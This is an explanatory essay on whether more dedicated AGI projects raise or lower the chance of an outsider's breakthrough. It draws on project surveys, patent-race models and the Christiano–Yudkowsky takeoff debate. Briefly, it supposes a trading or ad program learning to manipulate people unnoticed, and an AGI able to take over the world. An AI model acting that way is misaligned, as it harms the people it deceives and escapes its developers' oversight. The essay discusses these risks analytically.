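# Whether many dedicated AGI projects make a breakthrough from outside them more or less likely

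## What counts as a dedicated AGI project, and as a breakthrough from outside?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several dozen smaller organisations have set out to build it. Far more people work on software and machine learning for other reasons, such as improving translations, making search results more relevant or running a warehouse more cheaply. Some of their work also brings AGI closer, and one of them could make the decisive advance before any organisation that is trying to build AGI.

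More dedicated AGI projects could make a breakthrough from outside them more or less likely. Each new project is another competitor that may get there first. It also hires researchers and buys chips that people with other aims would have used, which economists call crowding out. But dedicated projects also publish papers, release tools and train people who later move elsewhere, and outsiders benefit from these spillovers without paying for them. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on what counts as a dedicated project and what counts as a breakthrough.

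### Defining the terms

Researchers disagree about what would qualify as AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, define it as systems that can do most paid work, in many fields, at least as well as humans. They also show that forecasts depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Prediction markets now point to the 2030s, so both dates may be much too late. The 69-year gap is still informative, because full automation requires employers to use the machines as well as engineers to build them.

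A dedicated project is an organised effort whose stated aim is to build AGI. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of expert opinion, applies the same test to "AGI labs". An outsider is a person, team or company whose stated aim at the time of the work was something else. Companies change their aims, so if a firm adopts AGI as a goal in 2024, its 2017 inventions still count as the work of an outsider.

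Anyone can check a classification by stated aim against public documents. But it ignores talent and resources, so the results can look odd. A hobbyist who writes code at weekends hoping to build a thinking machine runs a dedicated project, while a company with thousands of machine-learning engineers and no interest in AGI counts as an outsider.

### Three things "breakthrough" can mean

People use "breakthrough" for at least three events. It can mean the key idea, which is the method that later makes a general system possible. It can also mean the first demonstration that a single method works across many kinds of task, or the first finished system to reach an agreed threshold for AGI.

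Whether OpenAI's GPT models count as a breakthrough from outside depends on which event one calls the breakthrough. The "T" stands for transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017 while working on machine translation. *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a review of language models, recounts that OpenAI had started in December 2015 with the aim of making AGI benefit everyone. OpenAI's staff trained a series of ever larger transformers to predict text, and by 2020 a single model, GPT-3, could translate, answer questions and write simple code without separate training for each. So outsiders had the key idea, and a dedicated project demonstrated what it could do. People who think outsiders usually make the breakthroughs and people who think they rarely do could both accurately cite this episode.

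Nobody has built an AGI yet, partly because there is no settled definition of one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers the most precise proposal, which is that an AGI is an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Based on a standard theory of human intelligence, the paper lists ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, vision and mathematics. Each is worth 10% of a system's score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

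Models have improved a lot since then, but the breakdown of those scores is still useful for thinking about outsiders. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain new information. Suppose a university group studying memory loss in old age had found a method that closed this gap, and a large AI company had then built it into its next model and reached 100%. The company would have the first finished system, but a key idea would have come from outside. A rule that credited only one of them with the breakthrough would leave out the other's contribution.

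The score that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is a limited test of AGI because it leaves out physical skills and measures general cognitive ability rather than the specialised know-how that employers pay for. A system could therefore pass their threshold and fail RAND's, or the reverse, so which project counts as first to reach AGI could depend on the test.

### How many dedicated projects are there?

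The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, has twice tried to list every active AGI project in the world. For *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), GCRI director Seth Baum went through 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of proceedings from the field's main conference, and two online lists. He also ran keyword searches on Google and Google Scholar. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. Most of the projects were in companies or universities.

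Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, repeated the earlier survey with more sources. They added Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and they followed up suggestions from readers of the earlier survey. They counted a project as active if it had put out anything visible, such as a paper or a blog post, between 2018 and 2020. They found 72 projects in 37 countries, including countries where a project had only a partner or a second office. The projects were based in 23 countries.

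The difference between the two totals comes mostly from a change in methods, not from rapid growth. Fitzgerald and colleagues used their new methods to look back at 2017 and found that at least 70 projects had been running then. Of those 70, 57 were still active in 2020 and 13 had stopped, while 15 new ones had begun. With Baum's original methods, they would have found 13 projects that were new to the survey instead of 39. Together with the 33 survivors from the first list, that makes 46, one more than in 2017.

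Fitzgerald and colleagues put all three sets of projects through the same classification:

| | 2017, first list | 2017, recounted in 2020 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries, including partners | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| Private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Universities | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Publicly traded companies | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nonprofits | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government bodies | 4 | 4 | 3 |
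| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Up to about 15 full-time staff | 25 | 49 | 53 |
| About 15 to 50 | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| About 50 or more | 4 | 4 | 4 |

(The institutions add up to slightly more than the number of projects because a few projects had two homes. The staff bands are approximate, since the researchers also took account of funding, publications and other signs of size.)

The last row matters most here. The wider search turned up dozens of projects, none of them large. The four largest in 2020 were DeepMind in London, OpenAI in San Francisco, and two academic projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started both Lausanne projects, which tried to simulate brains on computers. The biggest projects had more than 100 full-time staff, and the smallest appeared to be one person's side project.

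A count of projects is therefore a poor measure of how much dedicated effort exists. If thirty hobbyists declare that they are building AGI, the count rises by more than 40%, but an outsider's prospects hardly change. Another project like OpenAI would change those prospects more. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that the winner could be "a small, underfunded group that just happens to get lucky". Such a win would surprise almost everyone, but it would not be a breakthrough from outside if the group had been trying to build AGI all along.

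The researchers treat 72 as a minimum. They searched only public sources, and only in English. Six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence until later, which suggests that a similar number were missed in 2020. The researchers also excluded another 39 organisations and individuals that said they were working on AGI, or something close to it, but showed little sign of doing so. Some of these may simply have wanted the attention the label brought.

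### Where the line is hard to draw

In their 2020 survey of AGI projects, Fitzgerald and colleagues considered Google Brain, then Google's main machine-learning research group, but excluded it as "not sufficiently focused on AGI", although its researchers had worked with DeepMind on the subject. The decision was defensible if projects are judged by their stated aims. But it meant the survey omitted one of the teams that had done most to make AGI possible, since Google Brain was behind much of the work on the transformer.

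The researchers also examined seven large technology companies, including Alibaba, Amazon and Apple, and found no AGI projects at any of them, though they could not be sure about Apple because of its reputation for secrecy. The chief scientist at Salesforce, which sells customer-service software, reportedly hoped to build AGI, but the researchers saw no sign that the company's AI group was working on it. In such cases, it makes sense to go by the aim of the team doing the work, rather than that of its boss or parent company. Even by that standard, another pair of researchers might well have excluded one or more of Baidu Research, Tencent AI Lab and Uber AI Labs, all of which the survey includes.

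A broader exclusion affected the results more. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a deep-learning group only if it explicitly said that it was trying to build AGI. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was already the dominant method in AI by 2020. They explained that without this rule there would have been too many groups to examine individually, and deep learning would have dominated the results. Every leading model today uses deep learning, and they acknowledged that the picture would look substantially different if AGI could come from these techniques.

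That rule is roughly right for comparing dedicated projects with outsiders, because it sorts by aim rather than method. But the survey doesn't count the outsiders. If most key ideas turn out to have come from people with other aims, that may only be because there were so many of them. One would need to know the size of both groups to say whether a typical dedicated researcher was more or less likely than a typical outsider to find something important.

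Nobody appears to have published a newer count. GCRI's *Artificial Intelligence* page still features the 2020 survey. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, last updated in November 2026, tracks the revenue, staff and computing resources of the main developers, but is not meant to list every organisation with AGI as its goal. The number of dedicated projects in 2026 is therefore unknown and may well be far above 72.

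The strongest models in late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose systems *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) discusses as the "critical pathways". In 2020, OpenAI was already one of the four largest dedicated projects, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it the year before. Google had a dedicated project in DeepMind, which it had owned since 2014, but it also ran Google Brain, which was not a dedicated project and which it merged into DeepMind in 2023. Anthropic did not exist until 2021, when former OpenAI staff founded it after disagreements over safety, including how quickly to release powerful models, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025). Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, which the survey had put in the same size band as OpenAI and DeepMind, are far behind.

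It makes more sense to classify an organisation by the kind of system it is openly working towards than by the name it uses, and by that test all three leading developers are dedicated AGI projects. The choice of test matters for one of them, Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". Keep the Future Human, a campaign website that lists what the heads of AI companies have said about their goals, notes that many people would regard the two as equivalent, but also that Amodei had not explicitly said he wanted to build it. A very literal reading of "stated aim" might therefore lead to the silly result that Anthropic counts as an outsider and its next advance as a breakthrough from outside.

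## In a simple race, what does adding projects do to an outsider's chance?

Suppose nobody knows which team will make the decisive advance, and each team has a fixed chance per year of making it, given that nobody has yet. Economists call this chance a hazard rate. Let m be the outsiders' combined hazard rate, and suppose there are N dedicated projects, each with a hazard rate of r. If the teams' chances are independent, their rates add up to m + Nr. The chance that an outsider is first is the outsiders' share of the total, m/(m + Nr), and the average wait until somebody succeeds is 1/(m + Nr) years.

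Nobody has measured these rates for AGI, so every rate below is made up to show how the model behaves. Let m be 2% and r be 1%. With no dedicated projects, an outsider is certain to be first, though it takes 50 years on average. With one project, the outsider's chance is 67% and the average wait is 33 years. With ten projects, the chance is 17% and the wait is about eight years. With a hundred, the chance is 2% and the wait is about one year. (The rates then add up to 102% a year, which is possible because a hazard rate is a pace. At that pace, the chance that somebody succeeds within a year is 64%.)

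The outsiders in this example stay equally good at research, with a rate of 2% throughout. They lose only because somebody else is likely to finish before they have had much time.

The formula works for any of the three kinds of breakthrough, as long as all the rates refer to the same kind. Outsiders are numerous and work on many problems, so their rate for finding a key idea might be as high as 10%, which would give them a 50% chance against ten projects at 1% each. Their rate for building the first finished system might be only 0.5%, which would give them a 5% chance against the same ten projects.

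### Adding spillovers and duplicated effort

Spillovers from dedicated projects raise the outsiders' rate. Suppose each project adds 0.2 percentage points to it, so that m is 2% + 0.2% × N. An outsider's chance is then 69% with one project, 29% with ten and 18% with a hundred. It stays above one in six however many projects there are, because each new project adds 0.2 points to the outsiders' rate and 1 point to the projects' own. Economists have long built spillovers into models of this kind. In *Tests of a Schumpeterian Model of R&D and Market Structure*, for instance, rivals capture part of the return on each firm's research.

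These spillovers slow the fall in the outsider's chance but would not reverse it, however large they were. If each project added 5 points to the outsiders' rate, their chance would still fall from 88% with one project towards 83% with very many. Each project adds a fixed amount to each side's rate, but outsiders had a rate of 2% before any projects existed, so a new project always raises the projects' joint rate by a larger percentage than the outsiders' rate.

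An outsider's chance can rise only if the projects' work overlaps. Ten teams that train similar neural networks on similar data do not have ten independent chances of success, and if they all follow the same wrong approach, they may have no chance at all. Suppose the projects' joint rate is 2% times the square root of the number of projects, so that doubling the rate takes four times as many projects. With spillovers still at 0.2 points per project, an outsider's chance is 52% with one project, 39% with ten and 52% again with a hundred.

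| Chance that an outsider is first, and average wait (illustrative) | 1 project | 10 projects | 100 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple race | 67%, 33 years | 17%, 8 years | 2%, 1 year |
| With spillovers | 69%, 31 years | 29%, 7 years | 18%, 10 months |
| With spillovers and duplicated effort | 52%, 24 years | 39%, 10 years | 52%, 2 years |

(A lone project has a rate of 2% in the last row and 1% in the others, so it makes more sense to compare numbers along each row than down the columns.)

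The square root is only a guess at how much effort the projects duplicate. *The road not taken*, an economics paper on how firms choose between lines of research, concludes that fiercer competition makes firms try a wider variety of approaches and duplicate less. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) lists several other models in which competition can have this effect. But *The road not taken* defines fiercer competition as anything that lowers firms' profits, which is different from adding more teams. If a hundredth AGI project did have good reason to try something new, the joint rate would grow almost in proportion to the number of projects, and the outsider's chance would be closer to 18% than to 52%.

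### When does an extra project help outsiders?

An outsider's chance of being first depends only on the ratio between the two rates, so the chance rises only if the outsiders' rate grows by a larger percentage than the projects' joint rate. In the example with duplicated effort, a second project raises the outsiders' rate by 9% and the joint rate by 41%, so the outsider's chance falls. A 101st project raises the outsiders' rate by 0.9% and the joint rate by 0.5%, so the chance rises slightly. The chance falls until there are ten projects and rises after that. The first project always lowers the chance, because with no projects it is 100%.

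Spillovers raise an outsider's chance only if they help outsiders more than they help the other dedicated projects, which are in a good position to use each other's papers. If a dedicated project publishes a method that makes everybody 10% faster, the breakthrough comes sooner but the outsider's chance stays the same. Dedicated projects also borrow ideas from outsiders, as OpenAI did with Google's transformer. If such borrowing raised each project's rate from 1% to 1.5%, an outsider facing ten projects in the spillover example would have a chance of 21% instead of 29%.

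Crowding out makes the condition even harder to meet, because it lowers the outsiders' rate directly. Suppose a hundred dedicated projects hire so many researchers and buy so many chips that they halve the outsiders' rate from 22% to 11%, while ten projects take too few to affect it. In the example with duplicated effort, going from ten projects to a hundred then lowers an outsider's chance from 39% to 35%, instead of raising it to 52%.

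The chances above are for an outsider being first eventually. Adding projects can lower that chance while raising the chance that an outsider is first within a given number of years. In the spillover example without duplication, an outsider's chance of being first within five years is 10% with no dedicated projects, 14% with ten and 18% with a hundred, while its chance of being first eventually falls from 100% to 18%. Without any spillovers, adding projects lowers both chances.

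### How rivals respond to each other

So far, each team's rate has been fixed. In practice, teams may work harder or give up when a new rival appears. Economists have studied this in models of patent races, where firms compete to invent something first.

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race between identical firms. The more a firm spends at the start, the higher its hazard rate. The first to succeed wins a prize and the rest get nothing. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total hazard rate, as in the formula above. Loury found that each firm spends less when it has more rivals, but the invention still comes sooner on average because the extra firms more than make up for the reduced effort.

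Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, got the opposite result for individual firms by changing one assumption. Their firms pay for research as they go and stop when somebody wins, and each spends at a higher rate when there are more rivals. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, explained why. A new rival lowers the reward each firm can expect. If firms pay everything up front, their cost stays the same, but if they pay as they go, their expected cost also falls because the race will probably end sooner.

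Reinganum's own model, in which firms can change their spending over time, gives the same result as Lee and Wilde's as long as the winner takes everything. If imitators can share the reward, the result may reverse. In an example where imitators earn as much as the inventor and all the firms then compete in the same market, each extra firm makes the others invest less. AI companies often copy each other's advances within months, so this case may be more relevant.

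AI developers have both kinds of cost. They commit large sums to data centres in advance, then pay salaries and electricity bills for as long as they stay in the race. *Patent Races and Market Structure*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Vickers, 1985), tried to combine the two, with laboratories paid for at the start and researchers paid until somebody wins. With both costs included, an extra rival could raise or lower each firm's effort.

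This disagreement is more about when the breakthrough comes than who makes it. The firms in these models are identical, so if all of them cut their effort by a fifth, each one's chance of winning is unchanged. An outsider's share changes only if it responds differently from the dedicated projects, and it probably would. A company that sells translation software gets paid for better translations whoever builds AGI, so ten new AGI projects give it little reason to speed up or slow down. Its chance therefore depends on how the dedicated projects respond to each other. In the simple race with ten projects, the outsider's chance is 17%. If rivalry pushes each project's rate up to 1.5%, as in Lee and Wilde's model, it falls to 12%. If rivalry discourages the projects, as in Loury's, and their rates drop to 0.5%, it rises to 29%.

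### When past work counts

All the models so far are "memoryless", meaning a team's chance of success depends only on what it is doing now. A project that has spent ten years on the problem has no advantage over one that started yesterday with the same budget. Vickers points out that these are not really models of races, since nobody can be ahead. This is a serious weakness when they are applied to AGI, because the leading developers have built up code, data and experienced staff that a newcomer lacks.

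The first model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) assumes that the longer a firm has spent on research, the more likely it is to succeed in the next moment if it hasn't already. One firm working alone can expect a profit, but if two firms both carry on until one succeeds, both can expect a loss. Under these conditions, the firm that starts first drives the other out, however small its head start.

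The leader will be the first to gain enough experience to expect to break even against a competitor. From then on it has no reason to quit, so the follower, which would still expect a loss, should drop out. Both firms can foresee this from the start, so the follower never competes, even though it might have won by luck.

Fudenberg and colleagues found that a follower can stay in the race if research has several stages, or if firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay. When firms need a preliminary invention before they can work on the final product, the follower may get it first and take the lead. In their model of the delay, a firm one step behind may gamble on a burst of effort to catch up, while a firm two or more steps behind gives up. As the delay gets shorter, the lead needed to end the contest shrinks towards zero.

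Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied two players who take turns to move towards a finishing line. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Who wins depends on each player's distance from the line, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. Vickers explains in his thesis that a player further from the line can still make the other give up if it wants the prize much more.

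Later models made the outcome less extreme. Harris and Vickers (1987) added luck in *Racing with Uncertainty* and found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap narrows. Doraszelski (2003) found nearly the reverse in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*. In his model, a firm that has accumulated a lot of knowledge can ease off because that knowledge may be enough to produce the discovery, so the follower eventually works harder than the leader. Doraszelski argues that this fits some real races better, such as the one to sequence the human genome. The company Celera Genomics joined that race as an underdog in 1998 and had a draft by 2000.

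These results concern rivals that want the same prize, but most outsiders do not want to build AGI. Another AGI start-up might close because OpenAI is ahead, but a hospital would not stop improving its software for reading X-rays for that reason. A dominant project could therefore improve an outsider's chance of finding the key idea if rivals give up. Suppose one of the ten projects in the simple race pulls so far ahead that the other nine disband. If their staff do not join the leader and its rate stays at 1%, the outsider's chance rises from 17% back to 67%. If the leader hires them all and its rate rises to 10%, the outsider's chance stays at 17%.

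An outsider that tries to build the first finished system, however, has joined the race, and if it is far behind, it has the same reasons to give up as any other follower. A key idea could in principle let it leap ahead, as the preliminary invention does in the two-stage model. But in that model, the inventing firm keeps its invention to itself, and rivals learn only that it exists. An outsider that publishes its idea, as Google's researchers did with the transformer, lets everyone start the second stage at the same time, and the projects with the most resources are then likely to be ahead again.

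### What a large number of projects indicates

Each new project makes it harder for outsiders to win, but a large number of projects can still be a good sign for them. People tend to found and fund AGI projects when they believe success is near, and if they are right, it may be near for outsiders too.

For example, suppose AGI is either near or far, with even odds. If it is near, outsiders have a combined rate of 4% and each dedicated project has a rate of 2%. If it is far, all the rates are a tenth as high. Investors have some idea which is true, so they fund ten projects 80% of the time if AGI is near and 20% of the time if it is far. Otherwise they fund only one.

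Someone who knows all this then learns that there are ten projects. By Bayes' rule, their probability that AGI is near rises from 50% to 80%, because (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. If they had learned that there was only one project, it would have fallen to 20%.

| Chance that an outsider is first within ten years (illustrative) | 1 project | 10 projects |
|---|---|---|
| If AGI is near | 30% | 15% |
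| If AGI is far | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| After learning how many projects investors funded | 9% | 13% |
| If somebody sets the number without knowing whether AGI is near | 17% | 9% |

Whether AGI is near or far, an outsider has a lower chance against ten projects than against one. But AGI is usually near when investors have funded ten projects, so someone who learns that they have funded ten rather than one should think an outsider more likely to succeed within ten years. If a government noticed this pattern and set up nine extra projects to help outsiders, it would not bring AGI any nearer for them, and it would cut their chance from 17% to 9%.

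This depends on how much investors know about AGI's timing. If they funded ten projects just as often when AGI was far away as when it was near, the number of projects would not indicate how near it was. An outsider's chance would then be lower with ten projects than with one, just as when somebody sets the number. Real investors also copy each other, so fifty new AGI companies may reflect one influential opinion instead of fifty separate judgements.

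The good sign from a large number of projects is also only about timing. In this example, an outsider's chance of eventually being first is 67% against one project and 17% against ten, whether AGI is near or far. A large number of projects would suggest that an outsider will win in the end only if it indicated something that favours outsiders in particular, such as a fall in the cost of experiments that lets small teams do work only large teams could do before.

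### Why resources matter more than the number of projects

The formula assumes that every dedicated project has the same rate, but only four of the 72 that Fitzgerald and colleagues found in 2020 were large. If each of the 72 had a rate of 1%, an outsider with a rate of 2% would have a 3% chance of being first. If the four large projects had rates of 1% and the other 68 had rates of 0.01%, the outsider's chance would be 30%. Adding 30 more small projects would lower that to 29%, while adding one more large project instead would lower it to 26%.

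It is therefore better to think of Nr as the combined output of all the money, staff and computing that dedicated projects have, however many organisations share them. Earlier models had allowed each firm only one project, but Sah and Stiglitz (1987), in *The Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms*, let a firm run several aimed at the same invention. They found that if the firms would compete hard on price once the product existed, the number of firms affects neither the total number of projects nor the effort that goes into each. Google DeepMind can likewise pursue several approaches at once, so five independent start-ups would not necessarily explore more approaches than one large company with five teams.

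Sah and Stiglitz presented this result as widely applicable, but Iidaka (2000) disputes that in *A Note on the 'Invariance of Market Innovation'*. It would be surprising if the division of resources never mattered. In Loury's model, doubling a firm's spending can more than double its hazard rate at lower levels of spending, but less than doubles it at higher levels. At those higher levels, splitting a large project into several smaller ones raises their combined hazard rate and lowers an outsider's chance.

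In the first range, mergers hurt outsiders. Suppose that building AGI takes a training run that no small team can afford, and that ten small projects have rates of 0.1% each. An outsider with a rate of 2% then has a 67% chance of being first. If the ten pool their money and their joint rate rises from 1% to 5%, the number of dedicated projects falls from ten to one, but the outsider's chance also falls, to 29%.

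## Could ordinary software become generally intelligent as a by-product?

Companies usually profit when their software can do more. A voice assistant that only sets alarms is worth less than one that can also book a flight and negotiate a refund. Translation software with some knowledge of chemistry will translate a chemistry paper better than software with none. If enough companies keep extending their products, one of them might build an AGI without intending to.

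*AI origin question*, a post by hairyfigment (2015) on the discussion site LessWrong, lists eight ways AGI might come about. Seven are programs that a company or government might want for other reasons: an improved Siri, a program that writes Google ads, one that writes spam, one that plays the stock market, one that makes viral music videos, an artificial programmer, and one that searches data for threats to national security. The eighth is uploads, or digital copies of human brains, which nobody would make by accident.

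Another user, Viliam, thought the stock-market program would benefit most from becoming general. Spam about nanotechnology only has to be interesting, but a program that buys shares in a nanotechnology company has to judge whether the company's plans are realistic, and do the same for companies in every other industry on the stock market. Viliam added that an incentive to solve a problem doesn't mean the problem has been solved.

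The incentive also has limits, because a more general system may cost more to run. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested in 2018 that developers could already build AI that would learn almost anything, given enough time. He said nobody did so because such systems would be very slow and generality did little for performance (discussed in Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). A translation company, for example, will pay for general knowledge if it improves the translations, but has no reason to pay for the ability to trade shares.

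### Would somebody build it on purpose first?

The main objection in the LessWrong thread came from a user called Manfred. He or she argued that if people know enough to make one of those seven programs generally intelligent "by mistake", they know enough to make an AGI intentionally, so AGI will most likely come from somebody who is trying to create it. In reply, hairyfigment asked how people would have got that knowledge, and whether somebody would have used it to make a lot of money before people could tell that it was enough for AGI.

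Both could be right, because Manfred was talking about the first finished system and the reply is mainly about the key idea. A trading firm could discover a new way for programs to learn, profit from it for years, and never realise how much more the method could do. Somebody else could then use it to build an AGI on purpose.

Manfred's objection does not quite show that a deliberate attempt would succeed first. The trading firm might keep its method secret, or other people might know about it without seeing its potential. There are also far more outsiders than people trying to build AGI. Suppose each person trying is 20 times as likely to succeed in a given year as each outsider, but there are 100 times as many outsiders. An outsider would then succeed first, by accident, 83% of the time. If the number of people trying doubles, that falls to 71%.

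The figure of 20 is invented and probably far too low for a finished system. With 1,000, an accident would come first only 9% of the time. A key idea can be a few lines of mathematics written for another purpose. But a finished AGI has to do most intellectual work, and it is hard to see how a company could give a program all those abilities without noticing. If a trading program started drafting contracts and designing circuits, its owners would probably want to see what else it could do, and once they made general ability their goal, they would be running a dedicated project.

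An outside company could therefore build an AGI by accident only if its program went from unremarkable to generally intelligent before it changed its plans. hairyfigment suggested that developers might miss one warning sign. A program that sells ads or trades shares might learn to manipulate people, and its developers would not be suspicious because manipulation helps it do its job. But an AGI would have many other abilities that were harder to overlook.

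Outsiders have a better chance of being first to demonstrate that one method works across many kinds of task. A company that just wanted a better assistant could build such a system deliberately, for commercial reasons.

hairyfigment also doubted that there would be credible dedicated projects, because the people then trying to build AGI "seem like kooks" with little support from respectable people. This was already out of date in November 2015, when Google owned DeepMind and OpenAI was a month from its launch.

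### General ability from many specialised services

AI could also become general as a collection of programs, even if no single program is general. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a world of "comprehensive AI services". One service translates, another recognises speech and a third designs aircraft parts. Other services interpret what a customer wants and coordinate the specialists. If no existing service can do a task, other services develop one that can. Together, the services can do whatever an AGI could.

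Drexler argues that advances in AI will allow people to automate every human task bit by bit. This includes the parts of AI research that people still do, so new services will arrive faster and faster as that research is gradually automated. In 2019 there were already programs that searched for better neural-network designs, although people had to tell them where to search. Drexler expected very capable services to exist before anyone built an AGI that acts on its own and improves itself, so such an AGI would have little to add.

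In this world, outsiders such as firms that sell translation or engineering software would supply much of the general ability, and none of them would need AGI as a goal. But it would be hard to say who had made the breakthrough. If a company that sorts medical records added the last missing service, the whole collection of services might then meet some agreed threshold for AGI. It would be odd to credit that company with the first finished system when thousands of others had built the rest.

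In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson quoted several critics of the report. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that specialised services would probably come first, since they need less computing. But he expected a single system to overtake them, because networks that learn a whole task had worked better than sets of separately designed parts in computer vision and language processing. Another critic pointed out that if many services need similar abilities, it may be more efficient to combine them into one. If these critics are right, outsiders have an advantage only until somebody can afford to train the combined system.

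Hanson was more sympathetic to Drexler. He thought people who expected one unified AI were forgetting how much internal structure large software systems need. He also thought they were making a mistake similar to that of Marx and Engels, who expected capitalist firms to merge into a few giants. Most scholars now think Marx and Engels were wrong, because a firm is often better off buying something than making it.

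### Many small steps or a few large ones

This disagreement reflects an older one about how innovation works. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argues that most innovation consists of many small improvements and occasional bigger ones. He cites the economic literature on innovation, as well as citation counts, which suggest that no academic field depends unusually heavily on a few big advances. He also thought that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks much too long, but progress can be fast even when it consists of small steps.

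If Hanson is right about the small steps, outsiders will contribute a great deal to AGI, but there may be no key idea for them to discover. Suppose AGI needs a thousand improvements and outsiders make 900 of them. A team trying to combine all thousand still has a clear advantage in building the first AGI over a team that needs only thirty of them for its translation software.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse AGI first, and it would already be extremely valuable. In an example that Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss, if a company can raise a certain sum to train an AGI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much six months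 earlier, train an AI that merely transformed the world, and make enormous profits for six months.

The early versions could well come from outsiders. But those versions would show everyone else what was possible, and Christiano expected people to see AGI coming and invest heavily. By the time AGI was close, an outsider would be competing with many well-funded projects and might well have become one itself. Gradual progress therefore makes an outsider less likely to finish first by accident, even if outsiders did much of the earlier work.

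Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, thinks that a few insights could matter far more than everything else. In his reply to Christiano's essay, he compares AI with a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases others that may split more. If every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 in the next round, the reaction dies out, but if they lead to 1,001, it grows. The designs of two such reactors would look nearly identical, but if each started with 1,000 neutrons, after 10,000 rounds the first would have almost none left and the second would have about 22 million.

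Yudkowsky also points to human evolution. Chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, but chimpanzees haven't got even a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI companies are trying to make their products useful. If a simple change would make an AI far more useful, somebody will probably make it early, while the AI is still weak. Yudkowsky replies that human evolution still shows that small changes to a brain can produce a huge range of abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for. Christiano's answer seems stronger on timing, because companies have good reason to look for such changes, but it does not show that they will find them one at a time.

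The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If AI developers were stuck for a long time because they lacked one insight, everything else they needed might be ready by the time somebody found it. AI could then jump from below human level to far above it.

This would give a small group of outsiders its best chance of finishing first, since the rest of the world would already have done most of the work. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, people who worried about AI a decade or two ago often discussed a scenario in which a small team with very little compute takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. The simple race from the previous section fits this scenario well, because a single discovery decides the winner.

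Yudkowsky nevertheless doesn't expect ordinary software to become an AGI by accident. He agrees that people with other aims will develop a lot of the technology, but thinks an explicit AGI project will complete the work, because it is "rather easier to build an AGI on purpose than by accident". He also expects the first AGI to be a research prototype, well ahead of anything companies are ready to sell. Both he and Christiano expect AGI to come from people who are trying to build it, which is notable because they disagree about almost everything else in the exchange.

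### How rare are sudden jumps?

An accidental AGI would probably require a sudden jump, since gradual progress would give its developers time to notice and change their aim. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for such jumps in the history of technology. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year. If the next record, set five years later, is 800, it represents 100 years of progress at the previous rate, which AI Impacts would call a jump of 95 years.

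AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the power of explosives and the strength of chess programs. Twelve of them, nearly a third, had at least one jump that equalled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate and was clearly out of line with the earlier trend. The share for technology in general should be lower, because the researchers picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps. Even in these trends, such jumps happened only about once per thousand years of data.

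Neither of the two AI trends jumped ahead by even ten years' worth of progress at once. Chess programs improved fairly steadily between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, did not make a ten-year jump in accuracy either, though there were only two earlier years of contest results to compare it with. AlexNet influenced AI far more than its gain in accuracy would suggest, so an important idea need not cause a large jump when it first appears.

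*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten events that caused the largest clear jumps. One was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest passenger ship. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but none had the range to cross the ocean, so the first crossing added all those years of progress to the transatlantic speed record at once. The winning pilots flew a modified bomber, so most of the technology came from people with another aim. But the pilots and several competitors were trying to cross the Atlantic, because the *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize.

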